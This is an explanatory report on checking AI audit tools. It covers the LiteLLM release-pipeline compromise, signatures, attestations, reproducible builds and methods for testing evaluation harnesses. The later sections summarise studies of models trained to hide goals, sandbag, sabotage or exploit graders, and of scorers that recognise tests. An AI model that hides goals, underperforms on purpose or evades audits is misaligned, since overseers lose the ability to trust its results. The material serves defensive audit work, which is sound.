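A lock file makes sure that an auditor installs the same file every time, but it can't show who built that file or from what source. At noon UTC on October 21, 2026, the newest version of LiteLLM on PyPI was malicious. An auditor who created a lock file then would have recorded the malicious package's hash, and every later installation would have passed the hash check.

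Signatures and attestations link a file to the person or pipeline that produced it. Reproducible builds let outsiders check whether the file was built from its public source code. LiteLLM 1.107.0, released in October, is a good test of these methods because the project had adopted several of them after the March attack.

### Hashes and signatures

The hashes in a lock file are reliable because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256. But the reference hash has to come from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. The Codecov customer could catch the altered script because the attacker hadn't also changed the hash on GitHub.

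A digital signature links a file to a signer, who holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Signing software computes the signature from the file's hash and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this file. It does not prove that the public key belongs to the project or that nobody else has obtained the private key.

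PyPI used to accept signatures made with PGP, an older system in which maintainers managed their own long-lived keys, but it no longer does. Trail of Bits, a security company, helped build the replacement. Its *Attestations* (2024) lists the new system's advantages as keys that are easier to use, stronger cryptography, a link to the source, and signatures that PyPI itself can verify.

Some projects still sign with stored keys. LiteLLM, for example, began signing its Docker images with one after March. In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, Dholakia advises users to fetch the public key from one fixed commit (a recorded change to the source code), whose contents nobody can alter without changing its hash. This protects users against a swapped public key, but not against an attacker who can get the project's own pipeline to sign something.

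### Signing without a stored key

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need to keep a private key. When a pipeline on GitHub publishes a package, it goes through these steps:

1. The pipeline creates a new pair of keys.
2. GitHub gives it an identity token stating which repository and which workflow (a file of automated instructions) is running.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that workflow. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
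4. The pipeline signs the package, and a public log records the signature. The log's operators can add entries, but they can't remove or change old ones without outsiders being able to tell.
5. The pipeline throws the private key away.

A verifier then checks that the signature matches the file, that the certificate came from Sigstore, that the signing took place during those ten minutes, and that the certificate names the right workflow. Auditors can easily get the last check wrong. Anyone with a GitHub account can obtain a genuine Sigstore certificate for their own workflow, so a valid signature means very little unless the auditor has decided beforehand whose signature to accept.

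Sigstore proves that a particular workflow signed a particular file at a particular time. Whoever controls the workflow can still sign whatever they like. The public log helps a project notice signatures it didn't intend to make, but only if somebody is watching the log.

### What an attestation adds

A plain signature on a file doesn't show what the signer is vouching for. The in-toto project provides a standard format for signed claims. An in-toto statement has a subject, which lists the names and hashes of one or more files, and a predicate, which contains the claim about them. One common claim is that a certain workflow built the file from a certain commit. According to Chainguard's *How to make package signing useful*, the claim could also be a full list of components or the results of a vulnerability scan, and people other than the publisher can sign claims. For example, an evaluation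 group that had reviewed a version of Inspect could sign a statement saying so for other auditors to rely on.

The signature on such a statement proves who made it, but the reader still has to decide whether to believe it. The SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades claims about how a file was built by how hard they would be to forge. At build level 1, the project supplies a record of the build, which may be unsigned. At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets out of reach of the build steps that the project defines.

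At Level 3, a compromised scanner that ran during a build might still be able to slip code into the package, but it shouldn't be able to forge the record of which workflow and commit the build started from. The build levels don't grade the source code or the people allowed to change it. When Dholakia announced LiteLLM's new pipeline in March, SLSA records were still listed as future work.

### Trusted publishing and attestations on PyPI

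Under trusted publishing, a project tells PyPI which repository and workflow may publish its releases. When the workflow runs, PyPI checks the workflow's identity token and issues an upload credential that lasts for minutes. According to PyPI's report on the March attack, attackers can use a stolen long-lived token much later, even if nobody noticed the theft, but must use a short-lived one at once. A project can also require someone to approve each release on GitHub before PyPI accepts it.

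Since November 2024, PyPI has also accepted attestations under the PEP 740 standard. Installers and users can retrieve and verify them through a public interface (PyPI, 2024). The attestations use Sigstore and depend on trusted publishing. Most projects that already published through GitHub's standard workflow for PyPI didn't have to change anything to get them.

An auditor can use this information when making a lock file. In *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* on snarky.ca, Brett Cannon, who wrote the standard for the pylock.toml lock file format, explains that the file can record each package's publisher. For version 26.0 of a package called packaging, the file lists GitHub as the host, pypa/packaging as the repository and publish.yml as the workflow. A short program can compare these details with PyPI's, and anyone reviewing a lock file update can see whether they have changed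 or disappeared.

The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* points out that the useful warning sign is a package losing attestations it used to have. A package that never had an attestation is not suspicious for lacking one.

Attestations spread fairly quickly at first, mostly because they were on by default. Around the launch, Sigstore reported more than 20,000 of them, and just over 5% of the 360 most downloaded packages had published some. Trail of Bits' *Are we PEP 740 yet?* tracks the same group of packages and marks those whose latest release has an attestation.

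Attestation coverage of audit tools is patchy at best. Version 0.3.233 of Inspect can't have a PyPI attestation, because AISI didn't upload it through trusted publishing. No one seems to have published a survey of the other main harnesses and interpretability libraries, such as the Language Model Evaluation Harness, TransformerLens and NNsight. PyPI shows how each file was uploaded, and auditors should check the exact version they plan to install, since a project can change its upload method between releases. They also need to check the dependencies, because an attested harness can still load an unattested package.

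### LiteLLM 1.107.0

LiteLLM's account of the October attack changed as its investigation went on. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), which LiteLLM published on October 23, corrects the project's earlier updates and is the version to rely on.

The trouble started on May 27, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally included a master key in a file in a public repository. The key gave access to an internal platform that the company used to run AI agents. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the keys to revoke, but they never revoked the master key. The platform held a GitHub token belonging to the account that owned LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The agents mostly proposed code changes, and a token for a limited service account would have been enough for that.

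On October 10, an attacker used the master key to get into the platform and took the owner's token, which gave the attacker control of every LiteLLM repository. The attacker used that control to collect more credentials, including tokens belonging to two engineers. Separate evidence in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack* supports this date. Zanki (2026) found workflows that had stolen secrets from LiteLLM's GitHub repository 11 days before the release. LiteLLM might have noticed the intruder during that time.

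LiteLLM keeps its release instructions in a separate repository from its source code. The attacker tried to change those instructions so they would fetch the package from elsewhere. Approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's powers to switch the rules off. The attacker then started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

Normally, the approval must come from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this requirement that week to publish fixes more often. Jensen and Wang think this made little difference, since an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the requirement anyway. They believe the attacker used two engineers' tokens to make the trail less noticeable.

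The pipeline published the malicious release at about 11:40 UTC on October 21. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and the release was frozen on PyPI by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people with access to its Docker registry. The package was available for about an hour and three-quarters, and the images for two hours and 40 minutes. An auditor who runs LiteLLM from an image should use the longer period when checking for exposure.

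Martin reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. As in March, the number of downloads is not the number of victims. But some theft clearly succeeded, because within about four and a half hours of the upload the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials gave access to. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach resulting from the release.

### What the checks would have found

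LiteLLM later wrote that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. An auditor who checked the Docker image's signature against LiteLLM's genuine public key would therefore have found it valid.

Trusted publishing would not have stopped the PyPI release either. PyPI had agreed to accept packages from LiteLLM's release workflow, and this package came from that workflow. A PyPI attestation would also have been valid and accurate, because it identifies the workflow that published a file but does not show who had been tampering with that workflow.

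LiteLLM's decision to separate its repositories probably made the attestation less informative. GitHub's identity token describes the repository where the workflow runs, which for LiteLLM is the release repository. That repository fetches the source from somewhere else, so an auditor could have confirmed that the usual releaser had published the package without learning which source it had used. The separation was a sensible way to keep publishing credentials away from the test software, but a verifier would also need a signed record of the source that the releaser fetched.

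In March, by contrast, the attackers used a stolen token to upload their packages directly to PyPI. They could not have obtained an attestation naming LiteLLM's workflow without running that workflow. If LiteLLM had already been using trusted publishing and attestations, the malicious versions would have stood out for having no attestation, as the later malicious Ultralytics versions did. Cannon makes this argument about a project that was attacked in the same way. But LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing only after the March attack, so nobody would have expected an attestation at the time.

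Trusted publishing prevents attacks that rely on stolen PyPI tokens. After March, the Mozilla.ai guide *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommended it because it "eliminates the attack vector entirely". Seven months later, attackers published another malicious version of the same package without needing a stolen token.

### Why the hardening after March was not enough

LiteLLM responded sensibly to the March attack. It isolated its security scans, moved releases to their own repository, stopped using long-lived credentials to publish and began signing its images. Dholakia and Jaff said at the time that they wanted users to be able to verify releases even if someone stole the credentials for PyPI or the image registry.

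The October attacker stole a more powerful token, one belonging to an owner of the GitHub organisation. An owner can change the organisation's repositories, approval rules and workflows, so all the new protections depended on one account. In its first post, LiteLLM said the attacker had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". Judging by the later analysis, the controls weren't independent, because the same token could switch off most of them. Two-factor authentication didn't help, because GitHub had issued the token after the owner completed it and didn't ask for a second factor again before sensitive changes.

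The March changes still helped somewhat. The approval rules on the release repository slowed the attacker and forced them to take a more noticeable route, which a project with better monitoring might have caught. But signatures and attestations would have helped users only if LiteLLM had kept control of the accounts behind them.

### What gave the release away

Comparing the release with the public source code did show that something was wrong. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes how the security company SafeDep compared every file in the release's source archive with the code on GitHub. The packages installed three files that were not in LiteLLM's public source. The source archive also left them out, and the only trace of them was one extra line in a settings file.

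The release's tag on GitHub pointed to code labelled version 1.108.0, but the archive matched a later commit, apart from five edited files. Four of those edits were harmless and also appeared in the previous legitimate version. An automatic check that rejected any package that differed from its public source would therefore have rejected good versions of LiteLLM along with the bad one, and users would probably have turned it off.

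Other LiteLLM releases have had similar irregularities. According to the release notes for *v1.99.0*, the PyPI package and the Docker image came from different commits, though the company expected them to work the same way. LiteLLM published one of the images for version 1.86.0 without a signature, so users who required one could not upgrade to it. Users who see harmless exceptions like these learn to ignore the same signs that would reveal an attack.

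### What LiteLLM changed after October

In the first hours, the LiteLLM team locked its public registries and removed everyone from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure was safe. It then began revoking every token for every internal system and outside service, including those it had no reason to suspect.

LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on October 23 and published the new key's fingerprint a week later, according to its incident page. Since version 1.111.0-dev.3, in mid-November, it has signed releases through Sigstore without a stored key. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) includes instructions for verifying a release by checking for a certificate that names a workflow on the main branch of LiteLLM's release repository.

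Because no signing key is stored, an attacker cannot copy one and use it elsewhere. But this change alone would not have exposed version 1.107.0. The October attacker controlled the release repository, so a release made the same way today would probably carry a certificate with the exact name verifiers expect. Tighter control over who can change that repository would prevent a repeat.

LiteLLM's list of blog posts shows that it also changed how often it releases new versions, began a trial of a version with long-term support, and brought in Trail of Bits to help harden the software. Some of the resulting fixes were still pending on November 23. A version that changes less often should suit auditors, who have little use for weekly features.

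In November LiteLLM also opened a private registry, where organisations can get fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities before the public does. The company's reason is that attackers can use AI to study a public fix and work out how to exploit the flaw. But until the company publishes the fix, auditors and other outsiders can't compare the private package with public source code.

### Reproducible builds

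SafeDep's comparison worked because the added files were easy to see in the finished packages. A few changed instructions inside a compiled program would have been much harder to find, because people can't easily compare compiled code with source code. Reproducible builds deal with this problem by ensuring that the same source and build steps always produce identical files, so anyone can rebuild a package and compare the hashes. An attacker who has taken over the project's pipeline would then also have to take over the rebuilders' machines to avoid detection.

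Reproducing a build proves that the published file corresponds to the source, but not that the source is harmless, so a package with openly malicious source code would pass. The result also depends on which source is rebuilt. Part of the xz backdoor was in the release archives but not in the public repository, so a rebuild from the archives would have reproduced the backdoor.

Most packages are reproducible only if developers work to make them so. Build tools tend to record the time or the name of the build folder, or to include files in whatever order the disk returned them. Each of these can change the hash without changing what the program does. Debian and other Linux distributions have spent years removing such differences, and most of Debian's packages now pass its reproducibility tests.

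A package written only in Python is fairly easy to reproduce, because it is essentially a compressed folder of source files. The main obstacle is that the installer often fetches the newest build tools at build time, so a rebuilder has to know which versions the project used. Google's OSS Rebuild project, announced in 2025, automates much of this work for popular packages on PyPI and other registries. It ignores trivial differences such as timestamps, which makes a match easier to achieve but requires someone to decide which differences are trivial.

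Packages with compiled parts are harder to reproduce because the rebuilder needs the same compiler, settings and system libraries, and must repeat the work for each type of machine. LiteLLM 1.107.0 came as seven packages for Linux, macOS and Windows, partly because the company has been rewriting its gateway in Rust, a compiled language.

GPU software is the hardest to verify by rebuilding. Building PyTorch from source can take hours on a powerful machine, and several of the NVIDIA libraries it relies on have no public source code, so outsiders can't rebuild them. Tools such as Triton also compile some GPU code on the user's machine while the program runs, to suit the graphics card. A rebuild that exactly matched the installed package would leave that step unchecked.

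An audit team could reasonably rebuild its harness and a few other Python packages that handle prompts, scores or credentials. For the lower layers, it will mostly have to make do with hashes and the suppliers' signatures.

### When the compiler itself is compromised

Rebuilding a package also fails to expose malicious code if everyone uses the same compromised compiler, such as Thompson's. All the rebuilders would get identical files containing that code.

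David A. Wheeler proposed a test for this, called diverse double-compiling, and described it most fully in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. The test requires the suspect compiler's source code and a second, unrelated compiler that can compile that source.

Call the suspect compiler A, its source code S and the unrelated compiler T. Write compile(S, X) for the program that results when compiler X translates S. An honest compiler of this kind, having translated its own source, satisfies A = compile(S, A). The tester then does the following:

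B = compile(S, T)

C = compile(S, B)

B's machine code will differ from A's, because T compiles the same source differently. But if T and A have both translated S faithfully, A and B should produce the same output when given the same input, so C should be identical to A, byte for byte.

Suppose A contains Thompson's trick, which adds hidden code whenever A translates S. T doesn't contain the trick, so B is clean, and so is C. A still contains the hidden code, so A and C differ, and the tester knows that the difference needs explaining.

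The second compiler, T, can itself contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this translation in the same way as the compiler being tested. To pass the test, an attacker would need to have compromised both compilers with matching malicious code, and would have to guess in advance which second compiler a tester might choose. Wheeler tested the GCC compiler this way, using an Intel compiler as T.

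A mismatch can have a harmless cause. When Wheeler first tried the method on Tiny C, a small compiler, the files differed partly because the compiler had copied a few stray bytes of memory into its output. The compilers must also give the same output every time, so the method needs reproducible builds. A match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source.

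In an audit, this test is most useful on the C compiler that built the Python interpreter. If the compiler passes, the tester can use it to rebuild the interpreter and then the compiled packages that run on top. This work suits a Linux distribution or a well-funded institute, which could do it once and publish the results for everyone. Outsiders can't apply the test to the whole of NVIDIA's GPU compiler because they don't have its full source. Clang, an open-source alternative, can compile programs written for NVIDIA's cards, but it normally relies on a closed-source NVIDIA tool for the last step.

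No known attack on AI software has used a compromised compiler. Attackers have had much easier options, such as using a key that its owner forgot to revoke, so most audit teams should fix such weaknesses first.

### Signing model weights

Auditors who download a model also need to check where its weights came from. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a model signing tool in April 2025. The tool calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder, puts the hashes in one in-toto statement and signs the statement, either through Sigstore or with a stored key. A verifier recalculates the hashes and checks the signature. The signature can cover the configuration file and tokenizer as well as the weights, so the check would also reveal a changed chat template.

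A valid signature proves that the files are the ones the signer released. NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue in 2025, but auditors can't yet expect every open model to have a signature. If a model has none, they can still record the hashes of the files they downloaded and ask the developer to confirm them.

Nobody can check the weights by rebuilding them as described above. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that repeating a training run doesn't give bit-for-bit identical results, so a hash can't show whether a model came from the training process its attestation describes. They add that existing attestation formats, including SLSA's and in-toto's, can't properly represent a model's ancestry, because one model may derive from several others across several organisations. Converting weights from one file format to another is usually repeatable, however, so an auditor who receives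 a converted copy can convert the original again and compare the two.

The table shows how these checks apply to the kinds of attack covered so far. The last two rows describe possible attacks, not publicly recorded incidents, and Thompson's compiler was a demonstration.

| What the attacker does | Example | Hash recorded before the attack | Signature or attestation | Rebuild from public source |
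|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alters an existing file or moves a version label | Codecov, Trivy | Exposes it | Exposes an altered file if the original was signed | Exposes it |
| Publishes under the same name in another registry | torchtriton | Exposes it | Missing, or names another publisher | Exposes it |
| Uploads a new version with a stolen registry token | LiteLLM in March, later Ultralytics versions | Can't judge a new version | Missing, which is a warning if earlier versions had one | Exposes it |
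| Takes over the release pipeline | LiteLLM in October | Can't judge a new version | Passes | Exposes it, if normal releases match their source |
| Adds malicious code as a trusted contributor | Probably xz Utils | Can't judge a new version | Passes | Exposes only code that is missing from the public source |
| Hides malicious code in a compiler | Thompson's demonstration | Can't judge a new version | Passes | Passes, unless someone also uses Wheeler's method |
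| Swaps a model's weights after release | Possible | Exposes it | Exposes it, if the developer signed the model | Not possible for trained weights |
| Trains hidden behaviour into a model before release | Possible | Can't judge a new model | Passes | Not possible for trained weights |

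## Testing the audit tools before trusting their results

An untampered tool can still produce wrong measurements. Checking hashes or signatures would not have revealed Inspect's scoring faults, for example, because the faulty code was exactly what AISI had released. Auditors therefore need to test what their tools do as well as check where the tools came from.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish whether a benchmark measures the right thing from whether the software runs it correctly, since the two are easy to confuse. Testing the tools checks only whether the software runs the benchmark correctly. It can show that a harness counts refusals accurately, but not that the number of refusals is a good measure of safety.

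Auditors can do two of the checks before the audit starts, one with prepared transcripts and one with a model that has a known fault. For the other three, which use the audit's own tasks or data, auditors repeat the evaluation on a second harness, rescore the saved replies with separate code, and read a random sample themselves.

### Known-answer tests

Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for searching evaluation logs, has built-in tests that check a scanner's results against known answers. In its documentation, Meridian Labs tells users to pick good examples from their existing transcripts and list each one's ID beside the expected answer. NIST, the US standards agency, describes designing and validating such a scanner as a loop, so auditors test it again after every change.

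The set needs harmless replies as well as harmful ones, since a scorer that flagged everything would catch every harmful reply. Ghafouri (2026) addressed this in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* by using matched pairs. Ghafouri started with 193 correct records of AI agents working in a test version of a hospital's patient database, then made 416 faulty copies, each with one clinical error, such as a dose ten times too high. A judge's score was the share of pairs in which it flagged only the faulty copy, minus the share in which it flagged only the correct record.

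Judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct records. They scored about zero on errors that left the answer unchanged, but about 0.8 on the same errors when they could also see the agent's actions and the database's responses.

A good judge can fail if the harness doesn't pass it the evidence it needs. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) proposes testing for this without a live judge. Where necessary, a stand-in program records what the judge would have received, and the tester checks that everything required is there.

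The test set can also have gaps. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) checked a set of programming tests by running them on 16 deliberately broken programs. The tests caught 15 but missed one that wrongly rearranged a list it had been given, because the only relevant test used a list that was already in order.

Known-answer tests on a scorer start from finished transcripts. They can't reveal a fault in the prompts, the gateway or the sandbox.

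### How many planted answers are enough?

Suppose a scorer misses a fraction q of harmful answers at random. It marks one planted harmful answer correctly with probability 1 − q, and all n of them correctly with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If the test is to expose the fault with 95% probability, the chance of a perfect result must be at most 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

For q = 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the auditors need 59 planted answers. For q = 1%, it gives 298.1, so they need 299. For small q, the result is approximately 3/q.

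The size of error that matters depends on how close the result is to a limit. In the earlier example, the model complies with 40 of 500 harmful requests, and the developer must hold it back if it complies with more than 25. A scorer would have to miss 15 of the 40, or 37.5%, to change the outcome, and seven planted answers would be enough to expose a scorer that missed that many. If the model had complied with 26 requests, missing just one would change the outcome, and the auditors would need 77 planted answers. Auditors don't know the true number beforehand, so they should plan for a close result.

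A perfect result on a few examples is weak evidence that an auditor is reliable. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested AI auditors from three companies on five transcripts known to contain cheating, and reports that all three reliably detected it. But an auditor that misses 45% of such cases still has a 5% chance of catching all five.

The formula also assumes that a sound scorer never misses. A fixed rule may catch every clear case, but the dedicated safety model described earlier missed 12% of compliances when working normally. At that rate, it would miss about seven of 59 planted answers. If tampering raised the rate to 17%, it would miss about ten, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Auditors can instead save such a scorer's marks on a fixed set of replies and compare any later version's marks with them, reply by reply.

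### When errors are not random

The calculation fails if the scorer's errors are concentrated in cases that the test leaves out. Ghafouri found an example in the benchmark's original grader, which caught 91% of the planted errors but passed all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. Those records account for essentially all of its misses. At an overall miss rate of 9%, the formula requires 32 planted errors. But if none of the planted errors had involved a skipped check, the grader would probably have passed the test, whether there were 32 of them or 3,000.

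Auditors can reduce this risk by planting several examples of each kind of harmful answer they care about. To rule out a 5% miss rate separately for each of eight kinds, they would need 59 examples of each, or 472 in all. The test would still cover only the kinds of error they have thought of.

Deliberate tampering could be worse, because the software might work correctly whenever it detected a test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. If a scorer could recognise planted answers, testing it with even a large number of them would not guarantee that it scored other answers correctly.

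Auditors can make a test harder for a tampered scorer to recognize by mixing planted replies in with the real ones, in the same format and under the audited model's name. They remove the planted replies before calculating the result. Suppose they add 59 known compliances to the 500 real replies, and the scorer flags only about 15 of them because it misses three quarters of all compliances. If it also reports 10 real compliances, the true number is probably about 40, though the sensible response is to replace the scorer. The planted replies have to be realistic, and they have to be private because a tampered scorer could contain a list of published ones.

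Independent code also helps, because two scorers that each miss 5% of replies, at random and independently, would both miss the same reply only 0.25% of the time. Errors in real programs are seldom this independent. In an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986, 27 people wrote programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Scorers that work in different ways are probably better than several similar ones. In Ghafouri's study, combining AI judges with a rule-based checker that had the full patient record caught 97% of the errors.

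### Models with planted behaviours

Auditors can test the whole chain, from the prompt to the final result, with a model organism, which is a model that researchers have trained to misbehave in a known way. Safety researchers have mostly used model organisms to test auditing methods, and the results show how much an auditor can expect from them when testing software.

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues published an early test of this kind. Their model exploited flaws in the system that graded it during training, and hid this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found its hidden goal. People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so researchers have since given AI agents the auditor's role. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one of the first such agents, in 2025,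 found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

AuditBench, released in February 2026, is a larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours by training the models on either sample conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. With ordinary chat alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

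In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviour. With it, the agent succeeded on AuditBench 59% of the time. When they tried it on an open copy of the model from March 2025, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 behaviours but never the underlying goal.

Two other studies included harmless models, so false alarms were possible. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained two models to hide their abilities on some tests and three to have harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had up to 160 hours of working time to tell them apart. It classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as hiding abilities. When it was also allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

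Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had more success with an easier problem. Their three saboteur models had not been trained to hide what they did. One researcher, working with an automated agent, identified all three within two hours and cleared both innocent models. The agent alone identified only one saboteur. It had usually flagged the bad behaviour in individual transcripts, but it lost those findings when it averaged or summarised results across thousands of transcripts.

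These success rates are too low for one failed search to show that the software is broken. Auditors need a planted behaviour that a working installation almost always finds. For example, the AuditBench agent, using only chat, identified the models with a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. If every run has that chance of success, a working installation would miss the behaviour three times in a row only about once in 4,000 attempts.

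Auditors should also confirm that a test model actually shows its planted behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, and only seven showed theirs clearly enough to pass.

White-box tools need extra caution. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same behaviours using seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models in each group showed them about equally often. Even so, how easily interpretability tools found a behaviour varied widely with the method. The behaviours were often harder to find when they were mixed into the model's normal training, which is probably closer to how real faults arise. A tool that finds a planted behaviour may therefore miss a natural one. Anthropic was reminded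 of this when its models misbehaved in cybersecurity incidents, and it acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment that severe.

Known natural behaviours could make up for some of this weakness. Kane and colleagues used one in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. Nobody planted this behaviour, and other researchers had already found prompts that trigger it.

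### Repeating the evaluation on a second harness

Running the same evaluation on a second harness can reveal faults in prompts and model settings that known-answer tests miss. The two harnesses should share as few dependencies as possible, which auditors can check by comparing their software bills of materials. For example, Inspect and EleutherAI's harness can both run local models through Hugging Face's transformers library, so a fault in that library could affect both results. A fault in a shared gateway, dataset or judge could do the same.

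Two sound harnesses can also disagree, as the programs for running MMLU did. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) ran one model through EleutherAI's harness, HELM and Inspect with nominally the same settings. Scores differed by up to 21.7 percentage points on a test of truthfulness and 22.7 on BBQ, again because each harness was scoring something different. Auditors have to match the prompts, settings and scoring rules before they can treat a difference in scores as evidence of a fault.

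Tests of audit tools also have to allow for chance. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one agent test of 95 tasks 23 times with the same set-up, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. With that much variation, two single runs of identical software would differ by more than 15 points about one time in 20. Averaging five runs of each version would lower that threshold to about 7 points, so a small change could still go undetected.

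Comparing individual replies is more informative than comparing totals. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) compared replies in the official records with those from new local runs, for three models on 14 of HELM's tests. In one test, the official replies from the Pythia model were empty and scored zero, while the local replies weren't. In another, the two runs used different examples even though they followed the same recipe.

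Suppose a second harness marks 30 replies as compliances that the first marked as refusals, and none the other way around. This is very unlikely to be chance. If both directions were equally likely, even ten disagreements would all go the same way only about one time in 500. But the second scorer might just be stricter, so someone still has to read the 30 replies.

### Re-scoring the logs and reading them

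Re-scoring takes much less compute than a new run because it uses replies the model has already given. It also removes chance differences between runs, so any difference in a fixed-rule score must come from the scoring. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a case where re-scoring was useful. The scoring code searched the judge's verdict for the word "CORRECT" and found it inside "INCORRECT", so it counted every wrong answer as right. The researchers had already read some wrong answers, so the totals could not be right. They had saved the transcripts, and re-scoring them took about 1,000 judge calls per model and only a few minutes.

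Someone who hasn't copied the original scorer should write the new scoring code. Rerunning the original scorer can show that the recorded scores are intact, but it will repeat any mistake in the scoring rule. Independently written rules will often disagree slightly. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* found that changing only how the software extracted answers from stored replies typically moved a score by 1.3 points, but in one case by 79.7.

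Re-scoring the logged replies with new code can't detect a bad prompt or a substituted model, and if the harness has altered the replies in its log, the new code will score the altered versions. People reading an altered log won't see the original replies either, though they may notice a question that makes no sense. Manual inspection is the third of seven steps in UK AISI's process for analysing transcripts.

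In the earlier example, the tampered harness marked 30 of the 500 replies wrongly. A random sample of 50 replies would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The chance would fall to 80% if only 15 replies were marked wrongly, and to 10% if only one was. The people checking the sample should see the replies without the harness's marks, so that the marks don't influence them.

A random sample of transcripts is good for estimating how often the scorer is wrong but poor for finding rare behaviour. The researcher in Treutlein and colleagues' study caught two of the saboteurs by reading the transcripts that the automated agent had scored as most worrying. That method depends on the scores being roughly right, so auditors should read a random sample as well as the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

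The table shows how the five checks would work on different faults in the 500-request example:

| Fault | Known-answer test | Planted-behaviour model | Second harness | Re-scoring | Random reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer misses compliances at random | Yes, with enough examples | Yes, if the model complies often | Yes, if it misses enough | Yes | Probably |
| The scorer misses them only for the audited model | Only with examples under that model's name | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
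| The prompt leaves out part of the request | No | Possibly | Yes | No | Yes, if the log has the exact prompt |
| The gateway sends requests to another model | No | Only through the same gateway | Only with a different gateway | No | Unlikely |
| The harness alters replies before logging them | No | Possibly | Yes | No | Unlikely |

### How other fields qualify their tools

Other industries have formal rules for deciding when to trust a testing tool. Aviation uses DO-330, published in 2011 alongside the DO-178C rules for aircraft software. A tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. The strictest requirements apply to tools that could put an error into the aircraft's software, such as code generators. A testing tool can only miss an error, so its requirements are lighter. Its users must state what it should do and show that it does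 so in the environment where they will use it. For the most critical software, the requirements are stricter if the tool's results are used to justify skipping other checks. Similar rules could be appropriate for an audit harness when a release decision depends on its result.

ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, also considers how likely people are to notice a tool's mistakes. A tool that could cause or miss a safety problem needs no qualification if other steps would almost certainly catch its error. By this reasoning, auditors who always re-score their logs with independent code can test the original scorer less thoroughly.

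Cryptography relies heavily on known-answer tests. NIST's validation programme sends prepared inputs to a company's implementation and compares the outputs with the correct ones. Under FIPS 140-3, an approved module must also test its own algorithms before using them, and stop working if it gets a wrong answer. An evaluation harness could easily do something similar by scoring a fixed set of replies at the start of each run and stopping if any score was wrong.

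ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, requires laboratories to validate the software that handles their data before using it and again after any change, including a change of settings. It allows them to treat widely used commercial software as sufficiently validated if they use it as intended. Auditors shouldn't make the same assumption about popular harnesses, because users have found many scoring faults in them. The standard also lists blind samples and comparisons with other laboratories among the ways to monitor results, and both suit AI audits well.

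These standards are hard to apply mainly because nobody knows the correct result for a new model. A cryptographic function has one right output for each input, and a chemistry laboratory can buy a sample with a certified amount of lead. But no one can supply a copy of an unreleased model certified to comply with exactly 8% of harmful requests. The aviation and vehicle standards also mainly address honest mistakes, so passing their tests would give little assurance against software designed to recognise a test.

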